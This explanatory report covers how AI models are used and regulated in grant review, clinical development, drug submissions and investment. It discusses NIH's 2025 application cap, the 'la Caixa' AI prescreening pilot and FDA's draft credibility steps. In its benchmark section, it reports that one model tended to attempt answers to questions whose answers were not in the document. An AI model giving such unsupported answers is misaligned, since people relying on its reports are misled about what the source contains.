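# Using AI models in grants, clinical development, regulatory submissions and investment memos

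## Four kinds of decision and the documents behind them

Funding agencies, drug companies, drug regulators and investors make costly decisions mainly by reading. A grant reviewer rarely visits the applicant's laboratory, and an official at a drug regulator judges a trial from other people's reports. Since the early 2020s, people in all of these organisations have begun to use AI models for parts of the reading and writing. AI models are programs that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules by hand. Most of the models used are large language models, which take in and produce text, but others work on images, such as microscope slides of tissue.

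A *model artifact* is any output of an AI model, such as a draft, table, score, summary or forecast, that enters the file used to make a decision. How much trust it deserves depends on what work the organisation delegated to the model, what check comes between the output and the decision, and who is responsible for errors. Judging these factors requires knowing how people make these decisions without a model.

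### Awarding a grant

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, a scientist applies for a grant by writing a research plan and a budget. An official of the scientist's university signs and submits the application, because the university is the legal recipient of the money. NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process* describes the two reviews that follow. First, a panel of mostly non-federal scientists judges the application's scientific and technical merit. Then an advisory council of the NIH institute that would fund the project considers whether the project serves that institute's mission. Council members can see the application and the panel's written summary.

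The director of the institute decides which applications to fund after taking advice from the council and staff (NIH, 2022), and a grants officer signs the award. With limited exceptions, US law requires a favourable recommendation from both the panel and the council before NIH can fund an application. The whole process takes nine to ten months, according to the University of Arizona's *NIH Peer Review Process*. Private foundations often use a shorter process, in which staff screen the applications, outside experts may comment, and a director or board approves the grants.

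A wrong decision harms the applicant whose better project was rejected and the patients it might have helped. Funding a weak project also wastes public or charitable money. Funders struggle to learn from wrong rejections because a rejected project often never runs, leaving no result to compare with the reviewers' opinion.

### Running a clinical trial

The *sponsor* of a trial is the company or institution that runs it and is legally responsible for it. The sponsor writes a protocol, a document that fixes in advance who may take part, what treatment they get, what doctors will measure and how statisticians will analyse the results. An ethics committee must approve the protocol. For a new drug, the sponsor also needs the regulator's permission, which in the United States means filing an Investigational New Drug application (IND).

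Many small decisions follow. Hospital staff compare each patient's records with the protocol's eligibility criteria, and the investigator (the doctor responsible for the trial at that hospital) confirms that the patient may enter. Later somebody measures the outcome. For some diseases this takes a blood test, while for others a specialist grades a scan or tissue sample. The investigator signs the protocol and is responsible for the records at that hospital, and the sponsor is responsible for the trial as a whole.

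Errors in eligibility harm trial participants. If nobody notices a disqualifying laboratory value, a patient with failing kidneys may receive a drug that their body cannot clear. Errors in outcome measurement mostly hurt people who were never in the trial, because careless grading can hide the effect of a useful drug and biased grading can make a useless one look effective.

### Submitting a drug for approval

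When the trials are finished, the sponsor sends regulators a *regulatory package*, the documents and data it uses to request permission to sell the drug. The standard format comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical rules. ICH (2021) divides the package into five modules. Module 1 contains regional forms and the proposed label, and Module 2 summarizes Modules 3 to 5. Module 3 covers how the drug is made and tested for quality, Module 4 contains the full reports of laboratory and animal studies, and Module 5 contains the full reports of human studies.

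The package therefore condenses the evidence in steps. Each study report summarises individual patient records, the Clinical Summary brings together several study reports, and the shorter Clinical Overview builds on the summary. ICH (2024) describes the overview as a critical analysis, which should draw on the summary and the study reports but mainly present conclusions and implications. So Module 2 contains both statements that a reader can trace to a table in Module 5 and the sponsor's judgements about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

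A responsible official of the sponsor signs the application. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve the drug. In the European Union, the European Commission decides, based on the opinion of a European Medicines Agency (EMA) committee. Reviewers can check the underlying reports and data, but the summaries influence where they look. If a side effect reported in Module 5 is missing from Module 2 and no reviewer notices, patients may take the drug without a warning on its label. Mistakes that make a good drug look worse, or that force the sponsor to resubmit, harm patients who have to wait for it.

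### Making an investment

Investment firms have no standard format like the ICH's, and practice varies. Typically a small team studies a company's data, talks to outside experts and writes a memo on the product, the evidence for it, the market, the price and the risks. The memo ends with a recommendation. An investment committee, usually made up of senior partners, discusses it and votes. One partner usually champions the proposal, and an authorised person signs the contract for the fund.

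The loss from a bad investment falls largely on the fund's investors, who may include pension funds and university endowments. A mistaken refusal to invest harms the company and perhaps its future customers. Outsiders rarely see the memo, so errors in it can go unnoticed for years.

### Work that a person can check

A *scoped task* has fixed inputs, a defined output and a stated use for that output. Output is *reviewable* when a qualified person can find its errors with less effort than it would take to redo the work.

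Suppose a sponsor needs every dose used in 60 study reports for a table in the Clinical Summary. A model reads the reports and produces a table with one row for each group of patients, giving the dose, the schedule and the page where it found them. A pharmacologist can check each row against the cited page, which is far quicker than reading 60 reports. Without page numbers, the pharmacologist would have to search each report, and checking the doses would take nearly as much work as extracting them. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong values because a dose that the model skipped has no row or page reference. To find omissions, the checker needs a separate count of the patient groups in each report.

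Suppose the sponsor asks the same model whether the drug is worth testing in people. Answering well requires weighing the animal results, the biology of the disease, the rival treatments and the cost of a trial. None of the 60 reports contains that answer. A reviewer can verify the facts in the answer, but she can judge the conclusion only by weighing the same considerations herself, and another competent reviewer might reach a different conclusion. If someone runs a trial, it may settle part of the question years later.

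A task can be scoped without its output being reviewable. If a model is asked for the percentage chance that a drug will pass its next trial, the inputs are clear and the output is a single number, but nobody can check that number when the model gives it. A loosely scoped task can still produce reviewable output. If the instruction is "look for anything odd in this manufacturing record", a person can check each oddity the model reports against the record.

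Drug regulators also use the term *context of use*, meaning the specific role and scope of a model in answering one stated question. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) list a well-defined context of use as one of ten principles. A wrong row in the dose table may do little damage in a background chapter but a great deal if a doctor uses it to choose the first dose for a volunteer. EMA therefore ties the amount of validation and oversight to the context of use and to model risk, which combines how much the decision relies on the model's output with how much harm a wrong decision would do.

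### Five kinds of delegated work

These organisations give models five kinds of work, which differ mainly in what a person can use to check the result.

| Kind of work | What the model returns | Example | What a person can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting | Values or statements copied from a source into a set form | Doses from study reports | The page behind each value |
| Drafting | New text based on supplied material | A summary of a trial's safety results | The source of each claim, plus a search for omissions |
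| Checking | Mismatches between a document and a record or rule | Differences between a factory's batch record and its written procedure | Each reported mismatch; missed ones stay hidden |
| Scoring | A grade or number on a fixed scale | The amount of scarring in a liver sample | Scores that trained people give the same item |
| Recommending | A proposed decision | Fund, enrol, approve or invest | The facts cited; for the judgement itself, at best a later result |

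In practice these categories overlap. A model that drafts a two-page summary of a 500-page report also selects which side effects to mention. If no person reads the grant applications that a model scores below the cut-off, the model has effectively rejected them. An organisation's label for a task is therefore weak evidence of how much it has delegated, and what people still read for themselves is better evidence.

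### What current models do with long documents

By the second half of 2026, leading models could copy numbers out of scientific papers with very few errors, but they were less dependable about what the numbers referred to. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven models on 18 papers about how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein, using instructions written by an expert and running every extraction five times. The models reported the two binding constants correctly in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but named the right preparation of the protein in only 80.7%. In the dose example, the equivalent mistake would be reporting a correct dose for the wrong patient group. Across the five runs, 76.4% of items were right every time, while 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. Comparing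 the models' answers also exposed several errors in the reference table that human experts had compiled.

Longer documents are harder, especially when the answer has to be complete. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports results on 100 tasks built on professional PDFs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met about 83% of the criteria set by experts, but it met every criterion on only 30.7% of the tasks. Models' typical failures included misreading charts, ignoring footnotes and relying on evidence that a later page supersedes. The figures probably understate performance on ordinary documents, because the test includes only tasks that at least two leading models had failed. The three researchers work for Surge AI, a data vendor with a commercial interest in the problem.

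Older results are consistent with this. *XL-DocBench* (2026), by researchers at Wuhan University and Microsoft, tested models from early 2026 on questions about documents with a median length of 211 pages, after the easier questions had been removed. The best system answered 44.0% correctly, and no system passed 31% on questions about whether a set of items was complete. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model that read the text in one pass, failed about a third of the questions whose answers were not in the document. The researchers attributed this to its tendency to attempt an answer anyway.

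Repeated editing can also corrupt a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of opposite instructions, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them again, so that a perfect model would return the original document. After 20 steps, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after two steps and 71.5% after 20, so a short trial would have overstated its reliability on longer tasks. Newer models may do better, but the errors in this study were few and severe, so someone skimming the result could miss them.

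METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, offers a broader measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete at a given success rate. The horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the figures are about 17.4 and 3.1 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. These horizons do not carry over directly to grant reviews or clinical summaries, because the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have success criteria that a program can test.

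METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress was more uneven where success depends on judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither exercise very closely resembles the work of a funding panel or an investment committee, but both are nearer to scoring and recommending than a software task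 is.

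## Grants: the NIH limit on AI-written applications and a foundation's screening pilot

Scientists use language models to write grant applications, and funders can use them to sort or assess the applications they receive. NIH limits what models may write for applicants and forbids its outside reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses models to pick out weak biomedical proposals and asks two people to confirm each rejection.

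### The NIH notice of July 2025

NIH set its limit in July 2025, in notice NOT-OD-25-132, because a small number of scientists had submitted far more applications than usual. NIH (2025) had evidence that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Three reviewers each write a critique of every application, so 40 applications require 120 critiques.

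The policy covers applications due on or after 25 September 2025. If AI has "substantially developed" an application, or any section of it, NIH does not regard it as the applicant's original ideas and will not consider it. NIH also accepts at most six applications a year from one principal investigator, including renewals, resubmissions and revisions. Only training grants and conference grants are exempt from this limit. According to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), a bulletin for university research offices, NIH assigns each application to a year based on the advisory council meeting that will consider it. The count for 2026 therefore began with the 25 September 2025 deadline, and the count for 2027 began with the 25 May 2026 deadline.

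If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, the federal office overseeing misconduct inquiries in health research. NIH can meanwhile disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. The sentence on sanctions is loosely worded because it mentions detecting AI without repeating "substantially". NIH presumably did not mean to punish the help it permits elsewhere in the notice.

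NIH allows AI help with "limited aspects" of an application or in "specific circumstances". In a later explanation, *Apply Responsibly* (2025), the agency described the purpose of such help as reducing administrative burden. Neither text lists permitted tasks. A scientist who has a model correct her grammar or reformat a budget table is probably safe, but one who has it write the whole research plan is not. It is much less clear whether a scientist may write a twelve-page plan herself and ask a model to condense it into the one-page summary that reviewers read first.

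The policy has hardly changed since. NIH (2025) issued a correction in August 2025 that fixed web links without changing the rules, and Washington University in St. Louis's summary for researchers, *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations*, still listed the limit of six applications in August 2026. Some universities, including the University of California, San Francisco, now require investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop the application (UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*). According to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, the Office of Research Integrity issued guidance in August 2026 that requires researchers to disclose the generative AI tools they use in preparing grants. Newer NIH documents also use a different term for AI. Under an executive order, NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026)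 replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though the definition covers ordinary AI systems.

The number of applications has kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 council meeting. For January 2027, the agency already had more than 35,000 before the small-business deadlines. To cope, most review panels now discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of about half. Panels vote the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and those applications can still win funding based on their written critiques.

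NIH did not attribute these numbers to AI. The cap was unlikely to keep them low, because only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. A limit of six stops someone from sending 40, but it has no effect on thousands of scientists who each send two instead of one. The January 2027 meeting was also the first under a new yearly count, so investigators who had reached the limit for 2026 could apply again.

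### Detecting what AI has "substantially developed"

NIH did not define "substantially", either as a share of the text or by the kind of work the model did. It wrote that it would use "the latest technology in detection of AI-generated content", but did not name a tool or give an error rate in the notice.

AI-text detectors estimate from a passage's wording how likely it is that a model wrote it, and even good ones sometimes flag human writing. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 human-written applications, and could wrongly flag more than 300 in a round the size of NIH's in May 2026. The share of flagged applications that are honest also depends on how common violations are. Suppose that, besides the 10,000 honest applications, 500 break the rule and the detector catches 80% of the violations. NIH would then have 500 flagged applications, 100 of them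 honest. If only 100 applications break the rule, the detector would catch 80 and still flag 100 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged applications would be honest. NIH could act only on very high scores, which would spare more honest applicants but miss more violations.

A better detector would not remove the main difficulty, because detectors measure wording and the rule concerns the origin of ideas. A scientist may develop a hypothesis herself, dictate it in broken English and have a model write the final text. Her application will contain strong traces of AI although every idea is hers. Another scientist may ask a model for a hypothesis and write it up in his own words, and a detector would find nothing.

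The harm from a mistaken flag depends on how NIH responds. If NIH only asks questions, the applicant can produce drafts, notes or earlier papers that show where the idea came from. If NIH refuses the application on the flag alone, an innocent applicant loses at least one application round, and the notice describes no way to contest the refusal. A mistaken flag after an award could do more harm, because staff salaries and ongoing experiments may depend on the grant.

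The cap avoids these problems of proof because NIH can count applications without error. Reviewers save time on each application NIH turns away, whoever wrote it. But the cap disadvantages productive scientists who write everything themselves, and also teams, because a project with several principal investigators counts against the limit too.

### Why funders want a limit

Figures from other funders support NIH's concern about reviewer capacity. Applications to 12 funders around the world were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, according to Research on Research Institute data reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Bids for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Proposals for the EU's Transition grants, which help researchers turn results into products, rose from 257 in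 2023 to 413 in 2024 and 611 in 2025, according to SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing*. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused these increases, and shrinking budgets elsewhere could also lead people to apply more often. Still, tools that make applications faster to write should increase their number, and AI agents that write and submit bids on their own may increase it further. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* expects the marginal cost of an application to fall to zero.

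Besides handling the volume of applications, reviewers have to tell good ones from weak ones. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of proposals in recent Marie Curie rounds fell below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. They connect the change to the spread of language models. If almost every proposal reads well, reviewers score almost all of them highly, and small differences that owe a lot to chance decide who wins.

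Originality is also a reasonable concern. Experiments fail and plans change, so a grant is partly a bet on the investigator's ability to work out what to do next. An application whose ideas came from a model is poor evidence of that ability.

NIH also warned of *fabricated references*, citations generated by a model to works that do not exist or do not support the claim. A reviewer can quickly look up one suspicious reference, but few will check a hundred. This is a weaker reason for the rule than the other two concerns, because NIH can penalise a false citation without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. A funder could also check every reference list against a publication database, which would at least catch citations to works that do not exist.

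### How model-assisted proposals fare in review

Public records contain only successful applications. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) analysed 221,425 funded abstracts from three agencies in the United States and Britain, but funded abstracts alone cannot show whether using a model helps an applicant win. Researchers also need the rejected proposals, which universities normally keep confidential.

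*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4,100 proposals to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across science and engineering. A group led by Dashun Wang at Northwestern University obtained the proposals from two large US research universities. The proposals had requested start dates from 2021 to 2025, and the group added the abstracts of 74,000 NIH and 57,000 NSF awards from the same years.

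Nobody had recorded which applicants used a model, so the group inferred it from the abstracts. It took 6,000 NSF abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had the model GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and write it out again. It then measured how often each word occurs in the human sentences and in the rewritten ones, and repeated the procedure for NIH. The estimate rests on a mixture:

rate of a word in the new text = (1 − α) × its rate in human text + α × its rate in model text

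Here α is the share of sentences that a model wrote or altered. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences and 11% of model sentences. If it occurs in 3% of the sentences in a new batch, α is 0.2, because 0.8 × 1% plus 0.2 × 11% equals 3%. The researchers combined the evidence from many words and chose the α that made the observed text most probable.

In all four sets of abstracts, α stayed roughly level until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. From then on, the individual abstracts formed two clusters, one near zero and one around 10–15%. An applicant whose abstract scores 12% cannot tell from the word "substantially" in the NIH notice whether she has broken the rule.

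The group then compared each investigator's proposals with the same investigator's other proposals, which removes fixed differences in talent or reputation. At NIH, moving from a low α (the 25th percentile) to a high one (the 75th) was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. NSF proposals showed no statistically significant link, but the NSF sample was less than half as large and may have been too small to detect a modest effect, so the two agencies may differ less than these results suggest. NIH awards with a high α also led to about 5% more publications in their first year or two, with no significant increase in highly cited papers.

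Proposals with more traces of AI were also less distinctive. The researchers used SPECTER2, a program that converts scientific texts into lists of numbers so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. They measured how far each abstract lay from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year and ranked the results. Abstracts with a high α ranked about 5 percentile points lower than those with a low α among NSF awards, and about 4 points lower among NIH awards. Smoother wording alone does not seem to explain the difference, because the GPT-3.5 versions of the 2021 abstracts, which kept the original content, were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals.

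As Qian and colleagues stress, none of this shows that the model caused the result. An investigator may use a model to write most of a routine follow-up to a successful project but write a risky new proposal herself. The follow-up would resemble funded work more closely, and would probably have a better chance of funding, even without the model. Comparing each investigator only with herself does not solve this problem, because her own projects differ in this way. The study also covers only two universities, and it measures traces of AI writing in abstracts, which give little evidence about who wrote the rest of the application.

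The measure also depends on the reference model. When the group rebuilt it with text from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant, though versions built on Claude and Llama gave broadly similar results to the original. The researchers think GPT-3.5 matches the period better, since most scientists who used a model in 2023 used ChatGPT. This weakness is tolerable in a study of averages, but it is a bigger problem for an agency that wants to accuse one person, because the agency does not know which model she used.

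The findings give NIH's rule mixed support. They support the fear that heavy use of models makes applications more like those the agency has already funded. But if models were supplying the ideas, one might expect proposals with a higher α to differ more from the investigator's own earlier proposals, and they did not. The proposals date from before the rule took effect, so the study cannot show whether the rule has changed anything. It does suggest that NIH could not have left the matter to its reviewers, who on average rated the model-assisted proposals at least as highly as the rest.

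### What reviewers may do with a model

NIH is stricter with its reviewers than with applicants. In June 2023, it barred reviewers from using language models and other generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques (notice NOT-OD-23-149, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, 2023). The reason was confidentiality. Applications contain unpublished data and ideas that a competitor could use, and reviewers promise to keep them secret. NIH said AI tools offer "no guarantee of where data are being sent, saved, viewed, or used" (quoted in AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process*, 2023).

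Critics replied that the ban also rules out useful help. Jake Michaelson, a geneticist at the University of Iowa, argued that a model could point out parts of a proposal that a reviewer had overlooked, or soften comments that sound petty. Other scientists noted that some models run on the reviewer's own computer and don't send data elsewhere, according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*. The confidentiality argument largely fails for such models.

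Medical journal editors Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) face the same question in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*. They keep their ban partly because a journal cannot verify which kind of tool a reviewer has used. They also worry that a confidential manuscript could influence what a private system later produces for the reviewer's own work, but this applies only to systems that retain the material they are given. The verification problem is real, but it also affects a total ban, because neither a journal nor NIH can monitor reviewers as they work.

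NSF's rule for reviewers is tied more closely to confidentiality. Its *Notice to Research Community* bars them from uploading any part of a proposal to AI tools that the agency has not approved. NSF does not ban applicants from using generative AI, but encourages them to state in the proposal how much they used it. This avoids false accusations but depends on applicants' honesty, and they may fear that disclosure will count against them.

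### The "la Caixa" screening pilot

The "la Caixa" Foundation funds health research in Spain and Portugal through an annual call that draws 500–700 applications and funds roughly one in twenty. About 200 outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and interview panels choose the winners from the best of them. The foundation built an AI screen to filter out some of the weakest proposals before the experts see them. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the screen in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation and the two firms that supplied the system, so they have an interest in its success, but they report its mistakes in some detail.

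The screen uses three fairly small language models that classify text instead of writing it. The foundation trained them on the full text of past proposals and the scores experts gave them, without any personal data about the applicants. Each model places a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. For the 2023 call, the bottom class meant scores below 5.54. The system flags a proposal only if all three models independently put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes on to full review.

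In 2022 the foundation ran the screen alongside its normal process without acting on the results, and in 2023 it began using the screen to reject proposals. Figures for 2025 come from a digest of Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Call | Proposals | Flagged by the models | Restored by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial run) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
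| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The trial run is the most informative of the three because every proposal also went through the full process, so the foundation could see which winners the screening would have removed. One of the 116 flagged proposals won a grant. With a success rate of about 5%, 116 proposals chosen at random would have included about six winners, so the models were clearly picking out weaker proposals.

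The human check did less well. Both reviewers had confirmed the removal of the flagged proposal that later won funding, and none of the 30 proposals they restored reached the interviews. The foundation had also given them 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and both reviewers would have discarded one that later won a grant. In 2023 one of the 35 restored proposals reached the interviews, but it did not receive a grant. The numbers are small, but a quick look by two experienced people seems to be a weak safeguard against the rare mistake of removing a proposal that would win funding, even when those people overrule the models in a quarter to well over a third of cases.

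The reviewers offered one possible reason in a workshop after the trial. They said that knowing the models had already marked the proposals for removal might prejudice them. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence *automation bias*. The foundation answered that reviewers should lean towards restoring a proposal, since an unnecessary full review does little harm and a wrong rejection can eliminate a good project. It decided against hiding the flags, because reviewers who did not know which proposals were at risk would have to assess each one as thoroughly as in a full review.

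Another reason is that the models have no criteria for good science and rely on how closely a new proposal resembles old ones with known scores. Both winners that the reviewers missed in the trial differed a lot from the projects that usually succeed in the call. Such screening therefore puts unusual proposals at the greatest disadvantage. If applicants who write with AI also drift towards recently funded work, as the Northwestern results suggest, the writing and the screening both push the funder's portfolio towards the kind of work that has been funded before.

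Since 2023 the foundation has been much less likely to notice such mistakes. The 63 proposals it removed that year never received expert scores, so nobody will learn whether any of them would have won. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues plan to retrain the models every year and to count removed proposals as examples of the bottom class. A wrong rejection would then train the models to reject similar proposals. The foundation could guard against this by sending a random sample of flagged proposals to full review each year and comparing the scores.

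The savings are modest. If three experts would have reviewed each removed proposal, the screen saved 189 full reviews in 2023 but required 196 quick checks of the 98 flagged proposals. Many of the reviewers doubted that this was worth the effort for a programme of this size, and some suggested a lottery among proposals that pass a basic screening. The foundation rejected the lottery because it considers about 30% of the proposals that reach expert review immature. It also sees the programme as a test for larger funders, where the savings would be greater.

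People are formally responsible for each rejection, which matters in Europe because data protection law gives individuals a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. However, when Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote, rejected applicants could not appeal. The system could show which sections of a proposal had raised or lowered its score, but it could not provide a scientific reason. The researchers' major concern was the lack of an appeal process, and they called for one because the human check is superficial and reviewers have an incentive to agree with the models.

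### Trials and rules of 2026

The "la Caixa" Foundation gives AI a smaller role in its 2026 call for healthcare research. Under its guide for evaluators, human experts score every eligible proposal, and the guide mentions no screening by models. Evaluators may use AI only to translate their comments or correct the grammar, and only if the text stays confidential. When they submit a report, an AI tool flags possible errors and inconsistencies, and the evaluator decides whether to change anything. Checking reports is far easier to supervise than rejecting proposals, because the evaluator has just written the report and can judge each objection at once.

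In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, announced eight changes to how it assesses grants from October 2026. It aims to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Some changes reduce the number of applications or have UKRI staff reject weak ones early, without using AI. UKRI will also hold interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards. An interview tests originality more directly than a text detector does, since an applicant who did not think through her own plan will struggle to defend it. UKRI presumably reserves interviews for some awards because they take a lot of time. Interviews can change outcomes. In the 2020 "la Caixa" call, proposals moved by an average of almost four places out of twelve between the experts' scores and the interviews, although it is unknown how many of those moves were improvements.

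UKRI is more cautious about AI assessment itself, and will start by comparing a model's conclusions on past applications with its own decisions. Smaller funders have already tried this. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 applications in which AI did as well as generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that the programme had funded. The AI ranking took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. MIT Solve's *The future of grant making* describes an earlier test of a system based on GPT-4, which was most reliable on basic eligibility, such as whether a proposal contained the required parts. The consultancy Technopolis Group cites results from a national programme in India, where automated screening risked excluding promising proposals before any expert saw them. It also notes that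 the hardest choices are usually among mid-ranked proposals, where a tool that finds the weakest ones helps least.

Testing a model on past applications is a sensible first step because it harms no applicant. However, the test measures agreement with earlier decisions, which were partly arbitrary. If the model favours a project that was rejected, there is seldom a result to show which judgment was right. High agreement can also be misleading, because funders publish their awards and the model's training data may identify the winners. To rule this out, UKRI would need to use applications decided after the model's training ended.

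## The FDA's seven-step test for evidence produced by a model

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends seven steps for drug companies to show that a model's output is trustworthy enough for its purpose. The test is based on the risk of relying on that output, whereas NIH's rule for grant applicants depends on how much of the text a model wrote. The guidance applies when a model produces information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These decisions include FDA's own, such as approving a drug, and some that companies make under FDA's rules, such as releasing a batch from the factory. The guidance doesn't cover models that FDA's staff use in their own work.

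FDA calls this kind of trust *credibility* and judges it separately for each context of use. A model that reliably separates sharp scans from blurred ones may be useless for measuring tumours, so a company needs new evidence for each use. The agency took its basic concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices. It also drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components that its drug centre received from 2016 to 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *DIA* that the drug and biologics centres had received more than 1,000 such submissions by June 2026, most of them in oncology.

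Even a final version of the guidance would only recommend the seven steps, because FDA guidance doesn't generally bind companies. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert of 24 August, describes the guidance as still a draft. It is probably still a draft in December 2026, but a company that plans to rely on it should check FDA's guidance database.

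FDA, like NIH, now calls AI "Super Intelligence", following Executive Order 14434 of September 2026. FDA (2026) says to expect both terms during the transition. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people.

### From the question to the model risk

Step 1 is to state the *question of interest*, the specific question the model will help answer. Step 2 is to define the *context of use*, which covers what the model does, how the company will use the output, and what other evidence bears on the question. Step 3 is to rate the model risk. The FDA illustrates these steps with two hypothetical drugs.

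Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after dosing. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that they can go home. Drug B is an injectable medicine sold in multidose vials. Its manufacturer wants to use an AI-based camera system to check the fill level of every vial.

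| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants are at low risk and do not need to stay in hospital after dosing? | Do the vials meet the specification for fill volume? |
| Context of use | The model alone sorts participants into low and high risk | The model looks for deviations in images of all vials, and staff separately measure a representative sample from each batch |
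| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

*Model influence* is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence on the question. *Decision consequence* is how severe the outcome of a wrong decision would be and how likely that outcome is. A company rates the two separately, and model risk rises with either.

The consequence rating does not depend on how the company uses the model. A patient who has the reaction at home may not get proper treatment in time, whether the decision to send them home came from a model or a doctor. Wrongly filled vials of Drug B can lead to medication errors, for example when a nurse cannot draw up the labelled amount. A company therefore can't lower the consequence rating by arguing that its model is accurate. It can lower the model's influence by giving more weight to other evidence,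 which is how Drug B gets a medium rating.

How well the sample protects patients depends on the type of fault. If the filling machine drifts and underfills a whole batch, even a few measurements will reveal it. But if the faults are scattered, with one vial in 1,000 underfilled, a sample of 20 vials has only about a 2% chance of including a faulty one, so nearly all such faults will get through unless the model finds them. FDA's low rating is still reasonable if the camera is added to existing checks, because a fault that the model misses would have escaped the sampling anyway. The rating would be harder to defend if the manufacturer had replaced another inspection with the model.

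### The evidence for each model

FDA ends both examples at Step 3 because the right evidence depends on the details of each development programme. In Step 4 the company writes a *credibility assessment plan*. According to FDA, the plan may cover the model's inputs, outputs and design, and why the company chose this approach. It may also cover the training data, how people labelled them, and how the company will test the finished model on data not used to build it. FDA may ask for very little of this for a low-risk model, but for a high-risk model it may ask for all of it and more.

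The sponsor of Drug A would probably need the full list. The earlier trials should provide good test data, because every participant stayed in hospital and staff watched for the reaction. The sponsor could train the model on some of these trials and keep another to test it.

A high overall accuracy would prove little. Suppose the test trial had 1,000 participants, 20 of whom had the reaction, and the model rates 600 people as low risk, including one of the 20. Of those 600, who would be sent home, 99.8% had no reaction, but neither did 98% of all participants. The share of reactions the model caught, 19 of 20 or 95%, is more informative. With only 20 cases, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%, so the model might miss one dangerous reaction in four. FDA asks for a confidence interval with every estimate of performance but does not say what result would be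 good enough.

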